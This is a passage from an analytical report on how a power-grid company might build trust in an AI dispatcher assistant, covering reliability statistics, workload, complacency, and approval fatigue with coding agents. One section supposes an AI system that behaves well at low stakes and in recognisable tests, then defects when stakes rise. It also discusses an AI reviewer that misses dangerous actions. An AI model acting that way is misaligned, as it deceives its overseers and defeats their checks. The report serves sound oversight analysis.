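For the grid assistant, suppose the company is 90% sure that the 0.1% failure rate from routine work also holds in emergencies, and thinks the rate could be as high as 20% if it doesn't. The chance of failure in the next emergency is then up to 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. Even if millions more routine successes reduced the 0.1% to zero, the chance would still be up to 2.0%. Almost all the risk comes from the 10% doubt about whether the routine record applies to emergencies, and more data entry does little to resolve that doubt.

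#### Emergencies unlike past cases

A system's reliability is specific to the conditions it operates in. Bishop and colleagues (2022) warned against using a vehicle's summer operation to predict how it will do in winter. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows how evidence from before a change can still have some value if assessors have good reason to believe that the new conditions are no more dangerous. It notes that existing standards don't specify how much weight to give such a judgement.

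That condition might hold when an assistant moves from one quiet region to another, but it can hardly hold when the assistant moves from log entries to emergencies, which are harder almost by definition. Even a record of handling emergencies may not cover the next one. If the last 20 were all overloads on hot afternoons, they are little evidence of how the assistant would handle an ice storm that brings down three lines at once.

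#### Failures that come together

The rule of three applies to independent trials, and emergencies often aren't independent. Suppose the 20 clean emergencies happened during four storms, and the assistant tends to do either well or badly throughout a storm. The company then has something closer to four trials than to 20, and the bound is 53% instead of 14%.

Pooling records from many control rooms has a similar weakness if the rooms all use the same model. Hsu and colleagues point out that when many agents share a platform, one bad component can put the same fault into all of them, and none of the records would show it.

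The assistant and the dispatcher can also fail in the same emergencies, so multiplying their failure rates can understate how often both fail. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this happens with programs that separate teams have written to do the same job. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program gets an input wrong, the other is more likely to get it wrong too. Suppose the assistant gives bad advice in 20% of emergencies and the dispatcher misses the right answer in 10%. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 2% of emergencies. If the assistant's failures all fall in the hardest fifth of emergencies, and the dispatcher's do too, both will fail in 10%.

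#### Model updates

A track record is evidence about the version of the assistant that produced it. Hsu and colleagues count the model, its tools, permissions and settings as parts of what an assessor has tested, and a material change to any of them can void or narrow a claim of reliability. A supplier may update a model several times a year, perhaps to improve something unrelated to the grid.

Updates damage the emergency record far more than the routine one, because a new version can rebuild its routine record within months. If the model changes every six months, each version will face at most about two emergencies. Handling both without failure would only put its failure rate below 78%, which is little basis for trust.

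Engineers would like to keep at least some of the old record after an update, especially one meant to improve the system. Bishop and colleagues allow this if the company can show convincingly that the change hasn't made the system less safe. That condition is hard to meet, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini had already noted that running the software for a long time seems to be the only way to be confident it hasn't. Bishop and colleagues add that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate go up and down without lasting improvement.

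The traditional rule for safety-critical systems is to change them as little as possible. A grid company could follow it by using a fixed version of the assistant for critical tasks and accepting updates only for routine work. The fixed version would then fall behind the updated one, and the record on routine tasks would come from a different system than the one dispatchers rely on in an emergency.

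### Simulated emergencies

If real emergencies are too rare, the company can create artificial ones, which might greatly shorten testing. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that acts ten times a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to reach their target, while one that acts once a month needs 16 days if engineers can run each test in a tenth of a second. They thought the 16-day figure too optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to run and someone also has to work out whether each answer is right.

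A grid assistant is fairly well suited to testing on simulated emergencies, because real ones are rare and it can respond to each one quickly. If each simulation takes two minutes, 3,000 of them take 100 hours. If the assistant handled all of them correctly, that would suggest a failure rate below 0.1% on the kinds of emergencies the simulator produces.

Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The limit is now whether anyone can trust the test equipment and its scoring. For example, a control-room assistant may find its remedies by trying them in the company's grid simulator. If the company then scores those remedies with the same simulator, an error in the simulator will affect both the remedy and its score, so a remedy that would fail on the real grid can pass.

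The failure rate in tests applies to real cases only if the test cases statistically resemble them, and a simulator can only produce emergencies that its designers thought of. Dramatic training scenarios are useful for finding weaknesses, but the share that the assistant passes isn't an estimate of how often it will succeed in practice.

Engineers can use the 20 real emergencies to check the simulator by rebuilding each one in it and comparing the result with what happened on the grid. If the two agree, engineers have more reason to think the other simulated cases are realistic. That agreement raises *P* in the formula for doubt, which thousands more simulated runs wouldn't do. *P* will still be below 100%, but simulated emergencies are much better evidence about real ones than log entries are.

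### Partners who wait for higher stakes

The assistant's failures discussed so far have been accidents. Economists have studied a more troubling case, in which one partner behaves well while little is at stake, then betrays the other when there is more to gain.

Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) models two partners who don't know each other's type. They set the stakes together, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray. A good type is willing to keep cooperating with another good type, while a bad type will betray sooner or later. In such models it makes sense to start small and raise the stakes gradually. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) finds that this lets good types cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

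Starting small can also expose a bad partner before they do much harm, but only if the stakes rise slowly. In *Starting Small in Project Choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) describe a manager and a new employee. In each period, the manager chooses how important a project to assign. The employee either does the work, which benefits both, or betrays the manager, which gains the employee more immediately but ends the relationship. All the payoffs grow with the importance of the project.

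Suppose that at the current stakes, cooperation pays the employee 1 per period and betrayal pays 20. The employee values a payoff in the next period at 90% of the same payoff now. Cooperating forever at these stakes is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so this employee is a bad type. The question is when the betrayal will come:

- If the stakes rise by 5% next period, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.05 × 20 = 19.9. Betraying now is worth 20, so the employee betrays now.
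- If the stakes double, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 × 20 = 37, so the employee works well for another period and then betrays.

More generally, suppose betrayal is worth *x* times as much as one period of cooperation, and the employee discounts by a factor *δ* per period. Waiting to betray becomes worthwhile if the stakes grow by a factor of more than (1 − 1/*x*)/*δ* per period, or about 5.6% growth in this example.

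Moving from routine work to emergencies usually raises the stakes suddenly. If the stakes stay low and then rise a thousandfold, the same employee would behave perfectly for up to 72 periods to reach the higher stakes. A good type would behave perfectly too, so by Bayes' rule, the clean record wouldn't change the manager's estimate of the probability that the employee is a bad type.

A manager impressed by early results may also be tempted to speed things up. Hua and Watson allow for this by letting the manager revise the plan along the way. An employee who expects good work to bring a quick promotion has more reason to wait.

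These models require a partner that gains from betrayal, can tell when the stakes are high and expects them to rise, so they don't describe an assistant that simply misreads a diagram. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) offers a closer comparison for ordinary limits of ability. In it, a buyer places a trial order to find out whether a supplier in a developing country can manage a large project. The supplier isn't hiding anything, so even a low-stakes trial is informative, provided it calls for the same abilities as the large project.

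If a system could behave differently when the stakes are high, no record at low stakes, however long, can rule that out. Raising the stakes in smaller steps would help, since it reduces what the system could gain by waiting to misbehave. Simulated emergencies would help only if the system couldn't tell them from real ones. An untrustworthy system that recognised the test would pass it, because it would have nothing to gain by failing.

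## What automating routine work does to workload

The RTE researchers expect an assistant that does routine work to lighten dispatchers' mental load as well as build their trust. Hospitals and railways have automated similar work and measured the effect on staff. Average workload usually fell, although the time saved was modest. It is much less clear whether such an assistant helps in the few minutes when a dispatcher has too much to do at once.

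### How researchers measure workload

Researchers most often measure workload by asking people about it. In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate a job they have just done on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. Researchers often drop the scales that don't fit the job. *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, a study of 40 clinicians, used only mental demand, time pressure and effort, because these suit note-writing.

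Another method is to add a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If the main job takes up most of a person's attention, they press late or miss the light. This measures spare capacity without relying on anyone's opinion, but it gives people more to do, which is hard to justify in a live control room.

Researchers can also look for physical signs of workload. Heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, tends to fall as mental demand rises. Pupils tend to widen, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better.

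These measures don't always agree. In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested a prototype called ACAT, which recommends how to keep a power grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. A single participant solved seven scenarios in a replica control room with and without the tool. In one scenario, the heart data suggested a higher workload without ACAT, but the participant rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher with it. One participant isn't enough to tell which measure was right.

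When workload is measured matters as much as which measure is used. A single rating at the end of an eight-hour shift may barely reflect a ten-minute crisis that overwhelmed the dispatcher, because the crisis took up only about 2% of the shift. To detect such peaks, researchers have to measure workload repeatedly during the shift.

### Less paperwork for doctors

Routine work takes time and interrupts other work. A dispatcher who looks away from the grid to type an entry has to work out afterwards what has changed. Having software do the typing should reduce both the time spent and the interruptions.

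The best evidence from real work comes from medicine. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) cites a study in which doctors spent 49% of their office day on records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, which records the consultation and drafts a note for them to check and sign.

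*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial by Lukac and colleagues, who randomly gave 238 doctors one of two scribes or none for two months. Doctors with a scribe called Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5% relative to the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, which could be chance. EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* puts the savings at 23 seconds and 5 seconds per note. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the savings in those visits may have been larger than these averages.

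DAX saved almost no time, but it reduced doctors' workload ratings at least as much as Nabla, which saved some. On a scale from 0 to 400, task load fell by 40 points with DAX and 32 with Nabla, relative to the control group. Work exhaustion, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 0.32 and 0.23. Both Nabla results narrowly missed statistical significance. Perhaps a visit is less tiring when the doctor doesn't have to remember every detail for the note. But the doctors also knew whether they had a scribe, and people who like a new tool may rate their work as easier.

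In a second randomised trial, which Gong and colleagues include in their review, Afshar and colleagues followed 66 clinicians for 24 weeks. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, an AI scribe saved them 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) of documentation a day and made them less exhausted, but didn't significantly increase their sense of professional fulfilment.

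Gong and colleagues combined results from several studies and found that scribes lowered ratings of time pressure and effort. The result for mental demand, probably the scale that matters most to a dispatcher, was uncertain enough that there may have been no effect. Burnout was less common with scribes, but most participants had volunteered to try them early, and studies rarely lasted more than three months.

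People's own estimates of the time they save can be far too high. In the pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, frequent users spent 13.6 minutes less per day writing notes, according to computer logs, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. Most clinicians in the pilot thought they were saving hours a week just in the time they worked outside clinic hours. The proportion with symptoms of burnout didn't change significantly.

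Savings can also look larger in simulations than in real work. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut documentation time by 69% in simulated visits, although the visits weren't significantly shorter overall. In real clinics, *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* found a reduction of 16%, or 1.8 minutes per appointment, and no change in after-hours documentation time. A grid company should probably expect a similar drop in savings between a demonstration and a real shift.

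Even real time savings don't necessarily become rest. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. TechTarget reports that clinicians who used a scribe for at least half their visits spent 27 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time. They also saw one more patient a week. If automation lightens the average workload in a control room, managers might likewise give each dispatcher a larger area to watch, which would leave less spare capacity for an incident.

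### Signallers during a disruption

The medical studies cover whole days or weeks, so they can't show what happens at the busiest times. A smaller railway study, *Impact of Automation*, comes closer. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson asked six signallers from a large London signal box to run a busy area in a training simulator. All six had worked there for at least five years and controlled the same area every day.

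Each signaller worked for half an hour with each of three levels of automation. At the lowest level, they set every train's route by hand. At the middle level, called auto-routes, the system sent trains along fixed paths, and the signaller dealt with any train that needed a different one. At the highest level, Automatic Route Setting (ARS) used the timetable to route trains and decide which should go first. After 15 minutes, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, so trains had to go around it.

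The signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 every two minutes. The table shows the average ratings before and after the closure, and how well the trains kept to the timetable over the whole half hour.

| Automation | Workload in normal running | Workload in disruption | Increase | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4.40 | 5.52 | 1.1 | 75% |
| Auto-routes | 3.31 | 4.37 | 1.1 | 82% |
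| ARS | 1.77 | 3.69 | 1.9 | 85% |

Signallers reported the lowest workload with ARS in both periods, and rated a disruption with ARS as less demanding than normal running by hand. When the platform closed, however, their workload rose most steeply with ARS, and the advantage of ARS over manual control shrank from 2.6 points to 1.8.

The steep rise seems to have happened because signallers suddenly had to take part again. ARS can't be relied on to make the right decisions during a disruption, so they had to keep it from sending trains to the closed platform by applying reminders, which are electronic blocks on a signal or piece of track. They spent five to seven times as long applying reminders with ARS as at the other two levels.

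Earl Wiener, who studied automation in aircraft cockpits, used the term "clumsy automation" for a more serious version of this problem, in which automation reduces workload when there is little to do and adds to it when there is a lot. ARS didn't meet that definition here, because it never made the signallers' workload higher than it was when they worked by hand. Balfe and colleagues suggest that it could be considered clumsy, though, because it helped less during the disruption.

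Real disruptions may be less favourable to ARS. The researchers deliberately limited phone calls and avoided incidents that required signallers to apply the rule book, although many railway disruptions involve many calls and frequent use of the rule book. In earlier research by the same group, signallers reported that automation did not reduce their workload when trains were running late or equipment had failed. The simulator study had only six participants and tested one kind of disruption, so it can't establish how ARS affects workload in disruptions generally.

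It does show one way automating routine work can help when workload peaks. Trains in the rest of the area still needed routes after the platform closed, and ARS kept setting them. An assistant that only files maintenance records would have no similar work to take over during an incident.

### The cost of checking

An assistant's output also creates work, because someone has to check it. Gong and colleagues call this the verification burden. They note that none of the 21 studies in their review measured it with a validated instrument, but some of the studies suggest AI can add more work than it removes. Radiologists reading prostate scans took 23.1 minutes per case with AI and 15.7 without it, though their workload ratings did not change significantly. When a children's emergency department introduced AI alerts for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the workload ratings of 40 staff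 rose from 43 to 57.

For a single task, the time saved is roughly

time by hand − time to check − (error rate × time to correct).

Suppose a log entry takes 60 seconds to type and 20 seconds to check. If 5% of the assistant's entries are wrong and each takes 40 seconds to correct, the dispatcher saves an average of 60 − 20 − 0.05 × 40 = 38 seconds per entry. Checking a switching plan properly, however, can mean working through the whole problem again. If the dispatcher could find a remedy in five minutes but needs six to understand the assistant's plan, using the assistant adds a minute even when its plan is right.

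This happened in the grid experiment with ACAT. The participant said that interpreting the tool's advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT identified parts of the grid by number, although operators know substations by name. It also too readily recommended cutting customers' power, which operators do only as a last resort. In one scenario, the participant took 918 seconds with the tool, compared with 468 the first time, without it. However, the solution with ACAT required smaller changes to the grid, and the participant was faster with the tool in some other scenarios. ACAT was an early prototype, as Wenskovitch and colleagues stress, so better labels alone might have saved a good deal of time.

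Routine output tends to be quicker to check than an emergency plan, which is an argument for the RTE order. But a 20-second check matters more when six alarms need a response than in a quiet hour.

Studies of more polished tools don't clearly show what happens to peak workload. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested 47 people in a simulated chemical plant control room. About half had an AI panel that gave the likely cause of a fault and the steps to fix it. This group rated their workload lower and reacted faster, but recovered the plant about as well as the group without the panel. Their pupils were narrower, which suggests less mental effort, but their skin conductance was higher, which can be a sign of stress.

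The group with AI also scored lower on situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening in the plant), although the paper's abstract describes an increase. Abbas and colleagues found that when a second fault set off a flood of alarms, people with the AI struggled to recover the plant and to follow the AI's recommendations precisely. The analysis was exploratory, so these results are best treated as warnings to test further.

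*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight users of GridOptions, a TenneT tool that recommends ways to prevent congestion. Only three users rated their workload, all as minimal, and the researchers had picked two of them because they were especially good with the tool. The test didn't include a stressful situation or a poor recommendation, so it is weak evidence of how much work the tool would create or save during an incident.

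### When there is too little to do

Automating routine work can leave operators with even less to do during quiet hours. The European Union Agency for Railways (2022) warns that too little work, or underload, is as bad for performance as too much. It cites accident reports and says the railways are starting to see a problem that aviation and, more recently, the car industry have already faced.

Mark Young and Neville Stanton have suggested that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when their work demands little attention. If they are right, a dispatcher who has been idle for two hours would have less attention available when an incident begins, even without any long-term loss of vigilance or skill.

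The signallers' behaviour fits part of this account. With ARS, they spent about six minutes of each 15-minute period on average sitting back and watching the screens, compared with about 20 seconds when they set routes by hand. Once the platform closed, they sat up and watched as actively as they did at the other levels. But they had been under light load for only 15 minutes, and signallers normally work for several hours at a time, so the experiment could not show whether a long quiet spell would have slowed them down.

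Underload is a reason to consider what work the assistant leaves for the dispatcher. An hour less of data entry may help a newcomer who can barely keep up, but a veteran on a quiet night shift may need other useful work to fill that hour.

### A shift with and without the assistant

Suppose a dispatcher has 300 minutes of work in an eight-hour shift. At 15:00 a line fails, and the next ten minutes bring 12 minutes of work:

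- 3 minutes to sort the alarms
- 5 minutes to choose and test a remedy
- 2 minutes to notify field crews and other control rooms
- 1 minute to find the right procedure
- 1 minute to log what happened

The dispatcher has to rush or postpone two minutes of this. The table compares three assistants that might help.

| Assistant | Work in the shift | Share of the shift | Work in the busiest ten minutes |
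|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 min | 63% | 12 min |
| Does paperwork in quiet hours | 240 min | 50% | 12 min |
| Does the same paperwork, but asks for approvals during the incident | 242 min | 50% | 14 min |
| Helps with logging, notifications and procedures during the incident only | 297 min | 62% | 9 min |

The first assistant saves an hour but doesn't change the busiest ten minutes. The second saves almost as much time overall but adds work to those minutes, so it is clumsy in Wiener's sense. Dispatchers who rated their workload at the end of the shift might well prefer either of these to the third, which saves only three minutes. But only the third leaves the dispatcher with less than ten minutes of work in the busiest ten minutes.

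The hour saved on paperwork could still help indirectly at the 15:00 peak. A less tired dispatcher may think faster, and one who has used the hour to test remedies for likely failures may choose one in two minutes rather than five. But this depends on dispatchers keeping the hour and using it to rest or prepare. Some of the doctors who saved time with scribes ended up seeing more patients.

### Routine tasks that pile up during incidents

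Some routine work increases in an emergency. On a quiet afternoon, a dispatcher may log a few switching actions and make a couple of calls. After a line failure, the dispatcher may have to log a dozen actions within minutes while telling field crews, power stations and neighbouring control rooms what is happening. The dispatcher may also have to look up a procedure that nobody has used for a year. The manual in the ACAT experiment, for example, gave operators 15 minutes to correct a dangerously low voltage and 30 for a dangerously high one, and allowed different remedies for each.

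These tasks are good candidates for an assistant, but they need different kinds of checking:

- Logging can mostly wait for a check. If the assistant records each action with its time, the dispatcher can correct the entries after the incident, as long as nobody acts on them before then.
- Notifications need a check before they go out, because a field crew could be hurt if a message names the wrong line. The assistant can still save time by filling in the time, place and recipients.
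- Procedures are fairly safe to retrieve automatically if the assistant shows the original page and the conditions under which it applies. A summary would give the dispatcher something else to verify.

There is some evidence that help with procedures reduces workload under pressure. Gong and colleagues include a simulation in which 44 doctors and nurses managed massive blood transfusions, emergencies in which a patient needs large amounts of blood quickly. Their average workload rating was 57.1 with decision-support software and 64.5 with paper. The difference is moderate, and a simulated patient can't reproduce all the pressure of a real one.

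The benefit from automating logging may be smaller than the shift example suggests, because busy people already put paperwork off. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* looked at AI scribes in 14 emergency departments. Staff finished their notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients admitted to hospital and 6.0 hours earlier for those sent home, which suggests they had often been putting notes off. If a dispatcher would have postponed the log entry anyway, the assistant doesn't free any time at the peak. But the dispatcher no longer has to remember the details, and colleagues can see an up-to-date log during the incident.

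A company that wants to reduce dispatchers' peak workload should choose tasks for the assistant by how much time they take during incidents, even if other tasks take up more of the week. It can make a first estimate by timing each kind of work in recordings of past incidents. It can then run the same simulated incident with and without the assistant, and ask dispatchers to rate their workload every two minutes, as Balfe and colleagues did.

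## Complacency and loss of skill

Starting with routine work could backfire even if all of it goes well. After months of correct log entries and simulation runs, dispatchers may check the assistant less and lose some of their own skill. They could then be worse at catching its first serious failure, and at taking over from it, than if they had never used it.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Checking less is often sensible, as the arithmetic for log entries showed, so a missed error doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to show that people checked too little given the errors they could expect.

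### Monitoring automation that never seems to change

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports classic experiments in which 40 people used a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic monitor checked a set of gauges for faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. The share of faults the monitor caught stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant monitor were substantially worse than the others at catching the faults it missed.

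*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the same design in more detail, with results from 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, of which a good monitor caught 14 and a poor one caught nine. People whose monitor alternated between good and poor were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with an unchanging monitor continued to catch few. Whether the unchanging monitor was good or poor made no significant difference. People seem to have become complacent more because the monitor's performance stayed the same than because it was highly reliable, but each of those subgroups had about six people, so the study could have missed a real difference.

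Participants also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. If they missed a fault, the simulator corrected it after ten seconds, so they might never find out. Operators have the same problem in control rooms that monitor the consequences of operations poorly.

When watching the gauges was their only task, people were very good at catching what the monitor missed, whether or not its reliability changed. Dispatchers nearly always have several tasks at once, and they will have more if managers use the time an assistant saves to give them a larger area to watch.

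Any monitor a grid company installed would be much more reliable than one that misses two faults every ten minutes. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once in a session. People busy with other tasks were more likely to miss that failure than people who only had to watch, and more likely to miss it late in the session than early. This test is closer to the situation of a dispatcher whose assistant has worked perfectly all year, though the session lasted only half an hour.

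### Looking without seeing

Dispatchers will mostly be judging an assistant's advice, not watching gauges. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied this task with 88 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an aid diagnosed the fault and offered to repair it. The researchers had warned students always to check the diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. The table shows how many students accepted the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong.

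| Earlier experience of the aid | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Had never seen it fail | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Had seen it fail once | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Twenty percent of the students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 5% of those who had. The length of the aid's good record made no significant difference. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, in which every further success makes operators a little less careful. But 20 faults in two hours is a short record compared with months of log entries.

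Among students who had seen the assistant work for a long time without failing, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but they kept opening about 92% of the readings they needed, compared with 97% among students who had seen an early failure.

However, people can open a reading without checking it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report another experiment with the same simulator. Of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed. Similarly, five of the 11 students who went wrong in the larger experiment had opened everything, and four of those five seemed to have taken in little of it.

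A grid company that logs which screens its dispatchers open could conclude that they check everything when some of them open the screens without paying attention to what is on them.

### When more automation makes failures harder

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment, and calculated how closely the amount of automation went with each outcome, on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages were:

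- 0.51 for performance while the automation worked
- −0.34 for performance after it broke down and people had to take over
- −0.29 for people's awareness of what was going on

More automation improved performance on routine work but worsened it when the automation failed. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. They found no safe middle level and concluded that each step up in automation probably carries some extra risk.

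The effect looked much steeper in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also recommends or chooses an action. In those experiments, the figure for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But only two of them measured this, and both came from a Berlin group that included two of the four people who wrote the meta-analysis. It is sensible to be careful when moving from analysis to recommendation, but the evidence for a sharp boundary there is weak.

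For a grid assistant, that step is the move from sorting alarms to proposing a switching order. A dispatcher who receives sorted alarms still has to work out what to do, but can skip that thinking when given a finished order, even on an ordinary day when the order is simple.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, though the three experiments with experts showed no clear difference. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about levels of automation also apply to experiments like these, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. If they are right, laboratory evidence for the RTE order is equally doubtful, and a company would have to rely mainly on evidence from its own control room.

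### Training with deliberate failures

If operators become complacent because they have never seen the assistant fail, trainers can deliberately show them failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried this in 2008 with 24 people and a similar fault-finding aid. Participants who experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. The training didn't solve the problem completely, since by Manzey and colleagues' count, 21% of the people in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis.

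The benefit may also be limited to the kind of failure people have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, let some trainees experience faults that the aid missed, and only told others that it might fail. The first group later overlooked fewer faults when the aid gave no alarm. But they were no better at checking its diagnoses and no less likely to follow a wrong one, as three-quarters of all participants did. Practice with missing alarms may therefore not help a dispatcher spot a bad switching plan, so trainers need to include bad plans as well.

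In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about training. They conclude that experts become complacent too and that simple practice doesn't overcome this. They also conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's advice instead of examining the evidence oneself. The training experiments are compatible with this if training lowers the risk without removing it.

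Experiencing a failure seems to reduce complacency more than hearing about one. This is in tension with the advice to tell dispatchers about an assistant's known weaknesses rather than let them run into simple errors, which make experts lose a lot of trust. Trainers could address this with simulated emergencies that include some deliberately wrong recommendations, using them for teaching as well as for testing how far dispatchers rely on the assistant. They can say beforehand that there will be errors, without saying which recommendations are wrong, and go through each error afterwards. Dispatchers then experience catching or missing an error, but they know that the trainers planted it.

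Their trust may still fall. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, trust recovered only partly from an early failure, even though the aid made no more mistakes for the next two hours. Some of that loss was probably useful, since the students who trusted the aid more were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong. These experiments lasted days at most, so we can't tell from them how often a company would need to repeat the training.

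### Trust and habit in the use of coding agents

A dispatcher may check the assistant's work less because experience has taught them that it is reliable, or because they have clicked "accept" so many times that they now do it without thinking. The log looks the same in both cases. If the supplier announced that an update had doubled the error rate, a dispatcher acting on trust would start checking more, but one acting out of habit might not.

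This habit can grow stronger because each time an operator skips a check and nothing goes wrong, the next check seems less necessary. A more reliable assistant prolongs this cycle. Reichenbach and colleagues expected to see it in their experiment, but two hours may have been too short.

The largest set of field data comes from software development. The AI company Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its agents, including Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and by around 750 sessions they did so in over 40%. Users also went from interrupting about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) to around 9%.

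Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, the extra interruptions are a good sign, because they show that programmers are still checking the agent's work.

The same figures could also have less welcome explanations. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by the Greek Courier, includes Anthropic's caveat that manual approval is the default setting, so some of the rise may come from people who always wanted to give the agent more freedom and eventually changed the setting.

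The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published its analysis in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to let the agent run from the start. In that case, the average would rise with experience even if no one had changed their behavior.

Interruptions are also a rough measure of oversight, since only 32% of them were to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent or give it context in about 3% of turns. Whether that is enough depends on how often the agent goes wrong.

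Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. How closely people examined an agent's work depended on time pressure as well as on their trust in the agent and the consequences of the action.

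Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93% of permission requests and that they stop paying close attention to them over time, which it calls approval fatigue. The 93% doesn't prove inattention, because accepting nearly every request is correct if nearly every request is fine. Interviews can establish that fatigue occurs, but not how much of the rise from 20% to 40% it explains.

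Better data could separate the two interpretations. The table lists some measurements and what each interpretation predicts.

| Measurement | If users now monitor the agent | If they are tired or acting out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions that users stop | Steady or rising with experience | Falling with experience |
| Time spent on each request before they turn approvals off | Longer for risky actions | Short for all actions |
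| Requests late in a long session or close to a deadline | Treated much like earlier ones | Accepted faster and refused less |
| Behaviour after a serious error | More checking of similar actions | Little lasting change |

The first measurement would be the most informative, but researchers would have to go back and find the harmful actions that nobody stopped. They would also need to follow the same people from their first session onwards, so that they don't mistake differences between light and heavy users for effects of experience. A grid company could collect all four measurements fairly easily, since it has few dispatchers and already records what they do.

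### Concentrating checks where errors matter

If a long series of checks tires people, each extra check lowers *d*, the chance of catching an error, for all the others. The rule that a check is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *H* > *c* doesn't account for this, because it applies to each check separately.

Suppose the assistant produces 190 log entries and ten important switching orders in a shift. As before, 1% are wrong, and an uncaught error in an order does harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes. Suppose also that a dispatcher who checks only the ten orders catches 90% of errors, while one who checks all 200 items catches 50%.

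Checking the orders saves 10 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 900 minutes if the dispatcher checks nothing else, but only 500 minutes if they check everything.

The 190 checks on entries, which weren't worth the time anyway, therefore removed 400 minutes' worth of protection from the orders. The drop from 90% to 50% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for dispatchers. Still, a company that requires approval for everything in order to be safe may make the most important orders less safe. It can have dispatchers check a small random sample of entries to find out if the error rate has changed.

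Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode along similar lines. The agent can read files, and edit those in the user's own project, without further checks, partly because users can review the edits later. A second AI model reviews actions that could do real damage. That model misses some dangerous actions, and Anthropic says the mode shouldn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, a category that clearly includes power grids.

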